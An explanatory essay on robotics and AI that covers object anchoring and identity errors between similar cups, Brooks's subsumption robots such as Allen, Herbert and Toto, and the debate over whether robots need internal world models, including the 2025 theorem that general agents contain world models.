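Suppose a robot has seen cup A on a table and anchored it as cup-1. A nearly identical cup, B, is in a cupboard the robot has never looked into. Someone takes A away, and later the robot sees a cup elsewhere on the table. The robot can reacquire cup-1 or acquire a new anchor, cup-2.

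Persson and colleagues compare a new object with an existing anchor by calculating several scores between 0 and 1. Four of them are:

```
class:     exp(−|p − q| / (p + q)), or 0 if the class labels differ
color:     (1 + correlation between the color histograms) / 2
size:      sum of the smaller dimensions / sum of the larger dimensions
position:  exp(−distance)
```

Here p and q are the classifier's confidence in its labels for the old and new sightings, respectively. The program compares the two objects' sizes along each of three dimensions. A fifth score depends on the time since the last sighting, but it can be left out because that time is the same in all the cases below.

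If the new cup is 1.2 meters from where A used to be, the position score is exp(−1.2) = 0.30. The other scores in this table are also for invented measurements, and the overall score is a plain average:

| What the robot sees | Class | Color | Size | Position | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup A, 0.2 m from its old place | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.82 | 0.94 |
| Cup A, 1.2 m from its old place | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
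| Cup B, 0.5 m from A's old place | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.61 | 0.87 |

The robot reacquires cup-1 if the overall score reaches a threshold. Different thresholds produce different mistakes:

| Threshold | A after a short move | A after a long move | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | Recognized | Recognized | Mistaken for A |
| 0.85 | Recognized | Lost | Mistaken for A |
| 0.90 | Recognized | Lost | Treated as new |
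| 0.95 | Lost | Lost | Treated as new |

No threshold gets all three cases right, because B scores higher than A does after a long move. Ignoring position would help only a little. The average of the other three scores is 0.977 for A and 0.960 for B, so a threshold of 0.97 would separate them. But if a shadow lowered A's color score from 0.96 to 0.90, A's average would fall to 0.957, below B's.

If the robot fails to recognize A, it gives A the new name cup-2 and keeps cup-1 in its model at a place where there is no longer a cup. It will probably discover the error when it goes to fetch cup-1, and it can then search. If it mistakes B for A, it gets no such warning. This mistake hardly matters if any clean cup will do, but it matters a great deal if A contains somebody's medicine, so the best matching threshold depends on the task.

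The system in *Fuzzy matching of visual cues in an unmanned airborne vehicle* (Andersson, Coradeschi and Saffiotti, 1999) ranked the candidates rather than relying on a single cutoff. If the best scores were close, it could zoom in on each candidate before choosing. In a simulated search for a small red Mercedes among four red cars, zooming in separated the best candidate from the others. It also lowered the scores of all the remaining candidates, including the best one, because loose matches score lower when measurements are more precise. A score of 0.87 can therefore mean different things at different distances, which is another problem with using a fixed threshold.

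Persson and colleagues trained classifiers to make the decision, using 5,400 comparisons that people had labeled as matches or non-matches. A trained classifier can combine the scores better than a plain average does. However, its only input is the scores, so if A and B produce the same scores, it gives both the same answer.

### A goal met with the wrong cup

Now suppose the robot's goal formula is ON(cup-1, tray), its threshold is 0.85, and the cup on the table is B.

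1. B scores 0.87, so the robot reacquires cup-1 and puts B's percept and position into the anchor.
2. The plan calls for picking up cup-1. The arm goes to the position in the anchor, and the touch sensors register a firm grip.
3. The robot puts the cup down on the tray, and track updates the anchor's position.
4. The camera shows the anchored cup standing on the tray. The robot adds ON(cup-1, tray) to its model, and the goal test passes.

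Cup A is still missing. Execution monitoring would not detect this, because every check concerns the object the anchor now points to, and that object is on the tray. Even with a flawless detector for ON, the result would be the same. Shakey's rule of naming an unmarked box after the nearest one on record could cause the same kind of error.

The mistake also becomes harder to detect over time, because once the signature contains B's measurements, B matches it almost perfectly. If the robot sees A again, it compares A with B's signature and may record A as a new cup. A designer could keep the original signature for comparison, or have the robot check something that differs between the cups, such as a mark under the base.

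### Words as predictions about actions

A robot can also test what an object is by handling it. In *Semiotic Schemas*, Roy (2005) sets two conditions for a grounded belief that a particular cup is on a table. The cup must have caused the belief through the senses, and the belief must predict what would happen if the robot acted on the cup. Roy considers Harnad's 1990 proposal incomplete because it covers only the first condition.

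Roy's schemas are networks of beliefs, actions and expected results. The schema for "cup" links several predictions to a single location. If the robot looks there, it should see a cup-shaped region. If it reaches there, its hand should touch something, and if it closes its gripper, it should get a stable grip. If a prediction fails, the robot has reason to be less confident that the object is a cup. A schema for a photograph would predict that the robot can see it but that reaching for it will fail.

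Roy's group implemented much of this on Ripley, a robot arm with cameras and touch sensors on its gripper, which worked at a round table and followed simple spoken requests. The schemas also help the robot resolve ambiguity. A circular shape could be a ball, a flat disc or a can seen from above, but the schemas predict a different side view for each, so the robot can lean over and look.

The robot keeps a separate copy of a schema for each object, which Roy describes as an "absorber" for the evidence it attributes to that object. Ripley could look away from the table and still match the objects to its stored copies when it looked back. A stored copy does the same job as an anchor and can fail in the same way. Cups A and B would both fulfill every prediction in the schema for "cup", so the robot would need a prediction about A in particular to tell them apart. If A had been full of coffee,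 Ripley could have weighed the cup, but a light cup might be B, or A after somebody had drunk the coffee.

### How well recent systems keep objects apart

Many current robots store objects in a 3D scene graph, a map whose nodes are objects and whose links are relations such as "on" or "inside". The objects often come from an open-vocabulary detector, which can look for objects by their ordinary names. This makes it much easier to find a cup, but the system still has to determine which cup it has found.

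Designers make this choice in different ways. *LOST-3DSG* (2026) describes objects in words, and if a "red and brown, wooden and metal hammer" appears somewhere new, the system treats it as probably the same hammer, moved. *Point-Level Refinable Semantic Mapping for Spatial Understanding* (2026) is more cautious. If a missing chair matches several identical chairs, the system doesn't restore its identity, and even a unique match has to recur three times in a row before it does. In the cup example, the hammer rule would risk mistaking B for A, while the chair rule would more often lose track of A.

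The opposite error is to record one object twice. *TRACKGRAPH* (2026) handles duplicates that arise when a robot returns to a place by comparing new objects with nearby old ones for overlap and visual similarity. That comparison would not include a cup that someone has carried to another room. The scene graph in *Show, Don't Tell* (2026) may contain several nodes for one object, and the system ranks them by score when a program queries the object.

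A high success rate at updating a map may not mean that the system keeps track of each object's identity. *DGSG-Mind* (2026) updated its map correctly in 43 of 50 trials in which objects appeared, disappeared or moved in front of a real robot. But it handles a move by deleting the object from the map and adding it again under a new identity, so a goal about cup-1 would no longer match any object in the map after the cup moved, even in a successful trial.

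Diaz-Pereda, Rodriguez-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *REMIND*, measured identity directly. Their system recognizes objects when a robot returns to a room after several minutes, using only an ordinary color camera. They scored it with IDF1, which penalizes both wrong identities and missed objects:

```
IDF1 = 2 × correct identifications / (identifications made + true sightings)
```

On the REMIND team's own indoor recordings, which include many objects of the same kind close together, REMIND scored 90.35%. DAM4SAM, which follows objects through video using a memory of earlier frames, scored 70.53%. MASA, which matches objects between neighboring frames, scored more than 36 points below REMIND. On ScanNet++, a public collection of indoor scenes, REMIND had the highest IDF1 in all settings but one, where MASA was slightly ahead.

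Diaz-Pereda and colleagues attribute swaps in systems like DAM4SAM to the way these handle each object separately. As an invented example, suppose the robot sees two cups and calculates these scores:

| | cup-1 | cup-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Left cup | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Right cup | 0.89 | 0.70 |

If each cup is matched separately, both match cup-1 best. REMIND instead chooses the best assignment for all objects together. Calling the left cup cup-2 and the right cup cup-1 gives a total of 1.77, while the reverse gives 1.60. REMIND also uses an object's surroundings and neighbors as evidence. This suits its intended setting, where the camera moves and the objects stay still, so 90% is probably too optimistic for a home where people carry cups around.

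When two objects look exactly alike, their history may be the only way to tell them apart. Persson and colleagues used the shell game, in which a ball is hidden under one of three identical cups. Their system had a rule that a hidden ball moves with the cup covering it, so it could update the ball's anchor without seeing the ball. In *Symbolic Learning and Reasoning with Noisy Data for Probabilistic Anchoring* (2020), Zuidberg Dos Martires, Kumar and colleagues learned such rules from sensor data and allowed for several possible locations at once.

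Hu, Gao and colleagues trained a neural network for a similar task in *Cross-Visibility-Gap Identity Persistence for 4D Scene Graphs* (2026). Two identical objects disappear into two identical containers, the containers change places, and the objects come out again. In simulation, the network identified every object correctly, while a version without memory got 57% right, barely better than guessing. On recordings from a real color and depth camera, the network got 36 out of 36 right, and the best control method got 28. With so few trials, a network with an error rate of several percent could still get a perfect score.

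The task requires that the containers can be tracked throughout, and Hu and colleagues limit their claim to one object per container. When they swapped the two containers' stored memories before the objects came out, the network identified each object according to the swapped memory. A mistake about which object went into which container would therefore cause it to give the wrong name.

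## How behavior-based robots act without stored goals

A behavior-based robot has no planner or central world model. It stores no names for objects, so it has nothing to anchor. Brooks's group at MIT began building such robots in the mid-1980s. The robots' control system, the subsumption architecture, connects sensors to motors through many small programs that run at the same time. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes the first version and a robot that used it to wander around laboratory areas and computer rooms. Unlike SRI, Brooks refused on principle to build an artificial environment for the robot.

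### Machines, wires and timers

The basic unit is a finite-state machine, a device that is always in one of a fixed set of states and moves to another when a specified event occurs. Brooks added timers to these machines, along with registers that hold the latest message from each input wire. The machines share no memory. In *New Approaches to Robotics*, Brooks describes the messages as simple numbers, typically 8 bits long, whose meaning depends on the design of both the sender and the receiver. A new message replaces the old one even if the receiving machine has not read the old one, and messages often got lost this way in the 1986 system.

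The 1986 paper prints the code of one machine, Avoid. Its inputs are a repulsive force, calculated from sonar echoes, and the heading that the robot would otherwise take:

| State | What the machine does | Next state |
|---|---|---|
| NIL | Waits until a force and a heading have both arrived | PLAN |
| PLAN | Combines them and stores the result | GO |
| GO | Tests whether the result is large enough to act on | START if it is, NIL if not |
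| START | Sends a movement command that follows the result | NIL |

PUSH1, Shakey's pushing routine, also ran from a table, but one of its rows tested whether the box had reached the target. Avoid has no such row, so for as long as the robot is switched on, it keeps returning to NIL and waiting for the next pair of messages.

A designer first builds a complete control system for the simplest ability, debugs it thoroughly and never alters it again. The designer then adds each new ability as a layer of further machines, whose wires can connect to the existing ones. A message on a new wire can inhibit a lower machine, which stops its output for a short time. It can also suppress a lower machine's usual input, which means the message replaces that input and the machine handles it as if it had come from the usual source.

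*Elephants Don't Play Chess* (Brooks, 1990) describes a later version in which each of these messages stays in effect for two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds in most of the robots. An upper layer therefore has to keep sending messages to stay in control. If it crashes or has nothing to send, the lower layer's own messages get through again after that time, without any program having to detect the failure.

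### Allen meets an obstacle

Allen, the group's first robot, had sonar range sensors and odometry, which estimates the robot's movement from its wheels. The bottom layer treated every sonar echo as a force pushing the robot away, added up the forces and moved the robot if the total was large enough. A separate reflex stopped the robot if something was directly ahead while it was driving forward. The second layer chose a random heading about every 10 seconds, and the third looked for distant places and steered the robot toward them.

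Suppose Allen is exploring when a person steps into its path:

1. The explore layer is sending a heading toward a distant place. Its messages suppress the random headings from the wander layer.
2. The robot adds this heading to the force from the sonar echoes. With nothing nearby, the force is small and Allen drives almost straight.
3. The person appears and the echoes come back sooner. The force grows, and the combined command turns the robot away. This command suppresses the bottom layer's own direction, but the bottom layer's force is already part of it.
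4. If the person is right in front, the halt reflex stops the robot, whatever heading the upper layers are sending.
5. The odometry shows the explore layer that Allen has not followed the heading, and the layer sends a corrected one.

To put invented numbers on step 3, let the heading pull with a strength of 2 and an obstacle *d* meters away push with a strength of 1/*d*². If the person stands 45 degrees to the right of the heading, the sum points in these directions:

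| Distance to the person | Push | Resulting direction |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 0.25 | 6° left of the heading |
| 1 m | 1 | 29° left |
| 0.5 m | 4 | 106° left |

If a person stands straight ahead at 0.8 meters, the push is 1.56 and the sum is only 0.44. That is below the threshold of 1.0 in Avoid's printed code, so the machine would send nothing. Under the two-tick rule, the bottom layer would then regain control and back the robot away. Beyond 1 meter, the sum would exceed the threshold and Allen would drive forward again. It would move back and forth about a meter from the person until one of them moved aside or the heading changed. An onlooker might think Allen was keeping a polite distance, but no register would store that distance.

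Brooks's group deliberately used a similar effect in Tom and Jerry, two toy cars whose whole control program fit on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer drove the cars toward moving objects and a lower one stopped them just before they hit anything, so they followed the objects at a short distance.

Allen does store a very limited goal. Brooks describes its upper layer as selecting a goal to head toward. This goal is a heading that lasts until the layer sends a new one. Avoiding collisions looks just as much like a goal to an onlooker, but no register stores it. Allen avoids collisions through the force formula, the halt reflex and the wiring that keeps both working under the upper layers.

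With so little memory, the robot depends heavily on each sensor reading. Gat (1998), in *On Three-Layer Architectures*, points out that a surface can reflect sonar away like a mirror, so that a reactive robot gets no echo and drives into it. A robot that remembered detecting a wall a moment ago could infer that it was probably still there.

### Herbert and the soda cans

Jonathan Connell programmed another of the group's robots, Herbert, to wander into people's offices and take empty soda cans from their desks. Connell's report, *A Colony Architecture for an Artificial Creature*, counts more than 40 behaviors running on 24 processors. The behaviors sent one another no messages. Each read some of the sensors and sent its output to an arbitration network, which drove the motors. One step could therefore lead to the next only by changing something that a sensor could detect:

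1. Herbert follows walls and avoids obstacles with 30 infrared proximity sensors.
2. A laser system measures depth across a 60-degree field in front of the robot, out to about 12 feet. When a behavior finds a shape like a soda can, it drives the robot until the arm is lined up with it.
3. The robot stops. The arm's behaviors monitor the wheels, and when the wheels stop turning, the arm starts to move.
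4. Sensors on the hand search for the can, and the arm moves the hand until there is a finger on each side of it.
5. The can interrupts an infrared beam between the fingers, and the hand closes.
6. Once the hand has grasped something, the arm retracts.
7. Herbert takes the can home, using its compass and proximity sensors.

A planner in the style of STRIPS would have made HOLDING(robot, can) a subgoal and recorded it in the world model after the grasp. Herbert has the beam and the hand instead:

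| What a planner would store | What Herbert senses | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| The robot is in position at the desk | The wheels are not turning | The arm starts searching |
| The hand is around the can | Something interrupts the beam | The fingers close |
| The robot is holding the can | The hand has grasped something | The arm retracts |

A person could therefore hand Herbert a can, and the hand would close and the arm retract as if the robot had found the can itself. If the can slipped out of its hand, Herbert would have no stored statement to correct, whereas Shakey's BLOCK routine could leave a false statement in the model after a failed push.

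But these readings are much less specific than the statements they replace. A pencil breaks the beam just as a can does. The wheels also stop when the robot is stuck, and the arm may then start searching an empty stretch of corridor. Hartley, a roboticist whose 1991 critique Gat quotes, tried letting behaviors communicate through the world this way but mostly did not find it useful, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts.

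Herbert's goal is mainly in the choice of behaviors: a test for can-like shapes, a grasping reflex and a way home. None refers to a particular can or determines when the job is finished. The rest of the goal is in the offices, where most can-shaped objects on desks are cans. If every desk had a pencil jar the shape and size of a can, Herbert would collect the jars with the same program.

Squirt, a 50-gram robot from the same laboratory, depended even more on its surroundings. It drove in a spiral until it found a dark spot and stopped there. After a sharp noise followed by a few minutes of silence, it drove toward where the noise had come from and looked for a dark spot again. Brooks reports that Squirt tended to move toward the center of activity. It had no behavior for finding people, so in a building where machines made most of the sharp noises, it would probably have ended up near the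 machines.

The evidence that Herbert worked is thin. In *Elephants Don't Play Chess*, Brooks lists what Connell demonstrated, including wall following, can recognition and picking up cans, but doesn't give the number of attempts. Gat calls the robot "very unreliable" and knows of no record that it ever completed a can retrieval flawlessly. Flawless retrieval is a strict standard for a robot meant to recover from its mistakes, since it excludes a run in which Herbert missed a can, searched again and got it. Gat, who worked on a competing architecture, also gives no failure counts. Still, a series of successful complete runs would have been the obvious result to report.

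Gat compares Herbert with Tooth, a robot completed in 1989, and with Tooth's outdoor successor, Rocky III. Tooth picked up styrofoam cups and carried them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. Tooth and Rocky III ran many dozens of trials without failing. Their layers gave advice to the layers below instead of overriding them, which may have helped, but Gat acknowledges that Herbert's task was much more ambitious. The comparison therefore can't show how much of the difference came from the architecture. Brooks wrote in *New Approaches to Robotics* that explicit experiments were relatively rare in robotics, computer vision and AI, and that researchers usually built demonstrations with no control experiment and very little quantitative data.

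### Toto, whose map is made of behaviors

Herbert could not be sent to a particular office, but Toto, which Maja Mataric programmed, could go to a chosen place. The subsumption architecture had no data structures in which to store a map, so Mataric built the map out of behaviors. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Mataric, 1990) divides the system into three layers.

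The lowest layer consists of reflex-like rules that together make the robot follow the boundaries of a room. As the robot moves, the second layer uses readings from 12 sonars and a compass to detect landmarks such as walls, corridors and cluttered areas. For instance, steady echoes from one side and a steady compass heading suggest a wall.

The third layer starts with a set of identical behaviors that don't yet represent anything. When Toto finds a new landmark, one of these behaviors becomes the node for that landmark and forms links with the nodes of neighboring landmarks. The node then becomes more active whenever the readings match its landmark, so the pattern of activity shows where the robot is. All the nodes do this at once, so the time needed to locate the robot doesn't grow with the map.

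A person selects a destination with push buttons on the robot. This activates the destination's node, and the activation spreads along the links. In a simplified version, it takes one step to cross each link:

```
corridor 1 -- wall 2 -- clutter 3 -- wall 4 (destination)
corridor 1 -- wall 5 -- corridor 6 -- wall 7 -- wall 4 (destination)
```

If Toto is in corridor 1, the activation arrives through wall 2 after three steps and through wall 5 after four, so the robot heads for wall 2. Mataric's network could find the route with the fewest landmarks or the physically shortest one, in time proportional to the map's size. No part of the robot stores the complete route. The activation also keeps spreading during the trip. If somebody carried Toto to wall 7 and it recognized the place, activation would already be arriving there directly from wall 4. PLANEX could recover from a similar disruption,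 but it had to search a stored plan for a kernel that was still true.

Toto therefore does have a stored goal, the active node, and a person can replace it without changing the program. The goal can only be to reach a place the robot has already visited, because nodes represent nothing else. The node is also part of the test for whether the goal has been reached, since Toto has arrived when its readings match the destination's landmark.

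Such a test can confuse two similar corridors, much as an anchoring system can confuse two similar cups. Mataric first gave Toto expectations based on what it had recently encountered, so it could find its place on the map again after getting lost. She then added a rough position estimate based on compass headings over time. Brooks reports that this made building and using the map significantly less ambiguous, but he gives no success rates.

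### What a new goal requires

A user can send Toto to another landmark by pushing a button, but most other changes of goal in these robots require engineering. To make Allen look for warm places, a designer could add a heat sensor and a machine that turns its readings into headings, then let these headings suppress those from the explore layer. The layers below would keep the robot from hitting things. But the designer would have to know which wire carried the heading and what its numbers meant. According to Hartley, this dependence on the internal details of lower layers was the main problem with the architecture, because even a small change to a low-level behavior or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller.

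Making Herbert collect cups would require a new shape test and perhaps a different hand. Restricting it to the cans in one office would be harder, because it would need a way to recognize that office, such as Toto's landmarks, and a way for that recognition to control the behaviors that look for cans. With Shakey, a person could name a different box or door in the typed command, as long as the planner had operators for the task.

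Subsumption robots were far from being able to carry out a goal such as "Block the door with box 2." In 1986 Brooks listed eight levels of competence, numbered 0 to 7. Allen's three layers covered levels 0 to 2, and Toto's map building and route planning belonged to level 3. Level 5 covered tasks involving identifiable objects, and level 6 covered plans for changing the world.

Tooth and Rocky III were reliable, but Gat calls them "not taskable" because giving them a different task meant rewriting their control program. Around 1991, at least three groups, working more or less independently, arrived at a similar solution. They kept fast reactive control for moving the robot, brought back a slow planner, and put a sequencer between them to choose which behaviors to run. Connell developed one of these systems and based its sequencer on subsumption.

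## The argument over whether robots need internal models

Brooks did not join the groups that put planners back on top of reactive robots. In *Intelligence Without Reason*, he denied the suspicion that he had exaggerated his case to pull people toward a moderate view and privately accepted the need for a hybrid. He thought the behavior-based approach could be extended to all intelligence, including human intelligence, and that experience would show whether he was right.

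### What Brooks rejected

Brooks rejected traditional AI representations and explicit representations of goals inside the machine, but he allowed partial models, in which each layer keeps only what matters for its own task. He also held that a robot could not obtain a complete model of its surroundings and did not need one to act competently. Critics often took him to oppose any representation of the world inside a robot, a criticism he called invalid.

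Brooks's example was Toto, the robot with a map made of behaviors. He credits it with expectations, plans and goals, but says that none of them requires a central, symbolic or manipulable representation. The distinction is subtle, because Toto does store its destination as an active node. But no program can combine that node with other conditions, as STRIPS could combine BLOCKED with INROOM in a single formula.

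In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man?*, Kirsh (1991) points out that the wires in Brooks's robots carry signals that vary with things in the world, such as edges. If such signals count as representations, Brooks uses representations too. Kirsh therefore asks which activities need concepts. A creature with the concept "red" can recognize what red apples and red paint have in common and consider whether another object might be red.

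### Evolutionary time

*Elephants Don't Play Chess* dates single-celled life to 3.5 billion years ago, vertebrates to 550 million, humans to 2.5 million and writing to less than 5,000. Humans have thus existed for less than half a percent of the time that vertebrates have. Brooks infers that moving around and sensing enough to survive are the hard part, and that language and reasoning are fairly simple to add once a creature can do both.

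The same dates can support the opposite conclusion. Perhaps progress sped up because symbols were the key invention, in which case researchers could start with them. Brooks replied that mobile robots based on symbols had performed worse than physically grounded ones. This reply relies on evidence from robots rather than from evolution, and there was little evidence from robots. He considered Allen better at comparable tasks than the Stanford Cart, an earlier robot that built world models, but acknowledged that Allen's tasks were of a different class from Shakey's.

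The time an ability took to evolve is also a poor measure of its difficulty. Evolution has no goal, so language may have appeared late only because few earlier animals would have benefited from it.

### Who does the abstraction

Brooks argued that researchers pick out the relevant facts before a program starts, "leaving little for the AI programs to do but search" (reprinted in Jordanous (2020), *Intelligence without Representation: A Historical Perspective*). In a classic planning puzzle, for example, a monkey has to reach some bananas, and researchers give the program a description in terms of boxes, bananas and what is above what. Deciding whether the bananas are rotten would require a quite different description.

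Shakey fits this description well, since SRI's programmers chose both the predicate BLOCKED and the actions that could change it. But Brooks objected mainly to Shakey's reliance on a complete internal model that programs could work on in place of the world. The prepared rooms made such a model look feasible. As he saw it, researchers could either wait for computer vision to produce such models in ordinary rooms or give up the methods that depended on them. He chose to give up the methods, partly because he thought the evidence from biology was against waiting.

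His best example comes from the Autonomous Land Vehicle, a 1980s US military research project. The vehicle first had to follow a paved road in daylight. The first programs built a three-dimensional model of the road ahead and planned a path along it, but the models were sometimes badly wrong. Teams at Martin Marietta and Carnegie Mellon then wrote programs that found the road in the camera image and steered to stay on it, without a three-dimensional model. Both teams' programs drove successfully. This comparison is more informative than one between Allen and Shakey, because the task stayed much the same while the method changed. However, following a road requires only information that is in the camera's view.

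Designers of behavior-based robots also have to abstract. Kirsh imagines a robot that recognizes doors by a top right corner and a bottom left corner in a suitable arrangement. This works as long as the robot stays upright and nobody installs a new kind of door. Kirsh considers finding such indicators one of the hardest problems for these designers. The designer still chooses what matters about a door, but builds that choice into a detector instead of a predicate. One advantage of the detector is that its designer must make it work on real doors.

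### The world as its own best model

Because a stored model can be out of date or incomplete, Brooks wanted robots to consult the world itself: "The trick is to sense it appropriately and often enough." For Shakey, this would have meant looking at the doorway after a push rather than trusting the statement that BLOCK had written.

Kirsh agrees that this works for a surprising range of activities, and uses jigsaw puzzles to explain why. A player can find the next piece by looking, or by trying a piece in the gap to see where it fails to fit. A correct piece never spoils a later move, so the player does not need to plan ahead. In general, the agent must be able to perceive enough cues from where it is, and actions that look right now must not cause irreversible trouble later.

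He lists five kinds of activity that fall outside these conditions:

- dealing with other agents, whose behavior has to be predicted;
- preparing for events beyond the reach of the senses;
- taking an objective view of a situation, for example to follow a new recipe or someone's advice;
- solving problems, such as how many sheets of paper will wrap a package;
- creative activities that no stimulus triggers, including much of language.

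Making tea for guests depends partly on things a robot cannot currently sense. The robot could pour and stir by watching the cup, but the number of cups depends on people in another room, and a sensible arrangement of the tray depends on what has yet to go on it and on the route to the parlor. Similarly, if someone tells a robot that box 2 is next door, the robot needs some way to keep that information until it gets there.

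The philosophers Andy Clark and Josefa Toribio made a related argument in 1994 about problems they called "representation-hungry", which involve absent or imaginary things, or things with no simple physical feature in common. An instruction to collect everything valuable in a room poses the last kind of problem, because a ring and a passport look nothing alike. Clark wrote in 1999, in a passage Jordanous reprints, that evidence of inner models would increase as tasks became more concerned with "the distal, abstract and non-existent".

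Brooks had a partial answer to such lists. He wrote that nobody complains when a medical expert system cannot climb mountains, so a behavior-based robot's inability to do some task today does not prove that it never will. This is a fair defense of unfinished research, but it doesn't explain how a robot could respond to something it cannot sense without storing anything about it. Once the robot stores something, the dispute is over how much it needs to store and in what form. Kirsh also attributes to Brooks the view that retrieving organized memories is too slow for most action, and replies that speakers choose among dozens of words within a few hundred milliseconds.

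In 1995, the vision researcher John Tsotsos expressed the objection about scaling mathematically. A robot that acts on what it sees has to search its images for something to act on. Tsotsos argued that this search is NP-hard if the robot cannot use explicit knowledge of its target, which means no known method solves every large case efficiently. A strictly behavior-based robot is not supposed to have such knowledge. The argument is a weaker objection to Herbert, whose designer built the shape of a soda can into its detector, than to a robot that has to look for whatever a person names.

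Brooks admitted that he could not show that his approach would scale, and said the same of symbolic AI. He pointed to a six-legged walking robot with 12 actuators and 20 sensors, and to its successor with 23 actuators and over 150 sensors. These robots are evidence that the method can coordinate a more complicated body, but they don't address Kirsh's tea tray example. Herbert is a better test of combining abilities. Brooks reports more than 100 successful can pickups and tens of trials of finding cans, but only one demonstration in which the robot found a can, picked it up and brought it back.

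### Physical grounding and software robots

Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis is that an intelligent system's representations must be grounded in the physical world through sensors and actuators, not typed input and output. He reports that in his group's experience, researchers who accept this soon stop needing traditional symbols. Harnad, by contrast, wanted to connect symbols to the senses so that a system could keep using them.

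The hypothesis led Brooks to treat mobile robots as the proper foundation for AI research. Etzioni (1993), in *Intelligence without Robots*, replies that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for this purpose, even for studying complete agents in real environments. An operating system or a database is also a real environment, and experiments in it need less money, effort and expertise. Etzioni's example is a "softbot", or software robot, that works in UNIX. It led the University of Washington group to study how to plan with incomplete information and how to alternate planning with execution. Etzioni argues that mobile robots draw attention from such questions to the mechanics of seeing and moving.

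Researchers can use softbots to study part of what went wrong with Shakey. Another user may delete a file that the softbot's model lists as present, just as someone may move a box. But a UNIX command that lists files returns their names as text, so turning sensor output into predicates takes almost no work. An experimenter can therefore learn from a softbot how to replan after a surprise, but very little about how to tell from a picture that a door is blocked.

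### How three-layer robots divided the work

Gat's 1998 account of three-layer architectures, the hybrids with a sequencer between reactive control and a planner, divides the work by how much each layer has to remember or predict. Applied to the blocking task, the division might look like this:

| Layer | Work | What it stores | In the blocking task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Controller | Fast loops from sensors to motors | Little or nothing, and only briefly | Keeps the box against the front bar |
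| Sequencer | Chooses which behavior runs and responds to failures | What has happened so far | Starts the push, and repositions the robot if the box slips away |
| Deliberator | Slow computation, such as planning | Predictions about the future | Finds another route if a door is shut |

The layers run at the same time, so the robot can keep avoiding obstacles while a planner works. In some systems the deliberator gives the sequencer a plan to carry out, while in others the sequencer controls the task and queries the deliberator for guidance. Designers also try to make the controller's behaviors detect their own failures, because the sequencer can only recover from failures that have been detected. A new task may then need only a new plan or sequence.

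Brooks dismissed early hybrids of this sort by comparing them to chess programs that suffer from the "horizon effect", which can push a loss just beyond the last move they examine and then treat it as avoided. He thought the reactive layer improved performance a little and put off the limitations of the reasoning system. He had a point about grounding, because a planner that uses BLOCKED still needs some program to determine when BLOCKED is true, and a better obstacle reflex doesn't supply one. But the hybrids solve a different problem, since the robot no longer has to stand still or drive blindly while it waits for a plan.

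### A theorem about general agents

In 1990 Brooks doubted that theory could soon decide between ways of organizing intelligence. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) have since proved, in *General agents contain world models*, that if an agent is good enough at a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an outsider can recover a predictive model of its environment from its choices alone.

The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent can fully observe the current one. The current state and the agent's action determine a fixed probability for each possible next state. The agent can also get from any state to any other, which excludes environments where something can break permanently. Richens and colleagues define a world model as an estimate of all these probabilities. A goal is a sequence of subgoals, such as reaching one state and then another, or a choice between several such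 sequences. Its depth is the number of subgoals in the longest sequence.

The proof uses goals that force a choice. Suppose a push from a certain spot gets the box into the doorway with probability 0.8, and an experimenter who doesn't know this figure offers the robot two ways to succeed:

1. Turn left first, then make ten such pushes, of which at most *k* get the box into the doorway.
2. Turn right first, then make ten such pushes, of which more than *k* do.

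The robot can return the box to the same spot between pushes but cannot influence how a push turns out, so a competent robot picks the more probable option. With *k* = 7, the second option has a probability of 0.68, so the robot turns right. With *k* = 8, the first has a probability of 0.62, so it turns left. From this change of direction, the experimenter can infer that the success rate is near 0.8. Repeating the procedure for every state and action produces the whole model.

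For a real probability *p*, the error of the estimate is limited by:

```
error ≤ √( 2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )
```

Here *n* is the greatest depth of goal the agent can handle, and δ is its failure rate compared with the best possible agent. With *p* = 0.8 and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 0.084 for depth 51 and 0.042 for depth 201. An agent that pursues longer goals must therefore contain a more accurate model. The theorem gives no useful limit at depth 1, and Richens and colleagues prove separately that an agent optimal only for immediate results need not contain a model. The limit is also less useful for rare events, because the error can be large compared with a very small probability.

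The experiment used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee did not apply to any of the agents. The models recovered from them were still accurate on average, and the error shrank as goal depth increased, at about the rate in the formula.

Richens and colleagues present Brooks as the opposing view, and their theorem does count against his claim that competent action doesn't require a complete model, if "competent" means able to pursue almost any goal with many steps. The theorem doesn't apply to Herbert, which had only one task. It shows only that the information in the model must be recoverable from the agent's behavior, which could be true of a network of small machines without shared memory. It doesn't show that the agent needs a central or symbolic model, or that it uses the model to plan.

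The theorem does not affect the argument from abstraction either, because it assumes that somebody has already chosen the list of states, including ones like "box in doorway". A robot with a camera has to derive such states from brightness values, and Brooks accused researchers of doing this work for their programs.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem also holds for agents that choose partly at random, if δ is below one half, and for agents that observe the state only partially. In the second case, an optimal agent's choices reveal the probabilities even if every state looks the same to the agent.

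Cifuentes explains that the goals in the proof refer to real states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. Because the goals have no time limit, the agent can move at random after the first choice until it has made the required attempts. If the goals referred to observations instead, an optimal agent would not need to know the underlying world. So a robot whose goal is effectively that its camera program outputs "blocked" could be perfect at producing that output while its behavior revealed little about doors.

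### Learned robots with and without world models

Many current robot policies have no separate component that predicts what an action will do. Richens and colleagues list several from 2023 and 2024 as model-free agents that generalize across tasks, and acknowledge that such successes have largely supported Brooks's view. But they also cite growing evidence that model-free agents learn models anyway.

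One of the studies they cite, by Thomas Bush and colleagues in 2025, examined an agent trained to play Sokoban, a computer puzzle about pushing boxes onto marked squares. Nobody had given the agent a model or a planning procedure. Bush and colleagues found internal states that corresponded to the routes along which it would later push boxes, and changing those states changed its behavior. The theorem of Richens and colleagues does not cover Sokoban, because a box pushed into a corner can never come out again. The agent also sees the whole grid, so the study provides little evidence about robots that have to find the boxes first.

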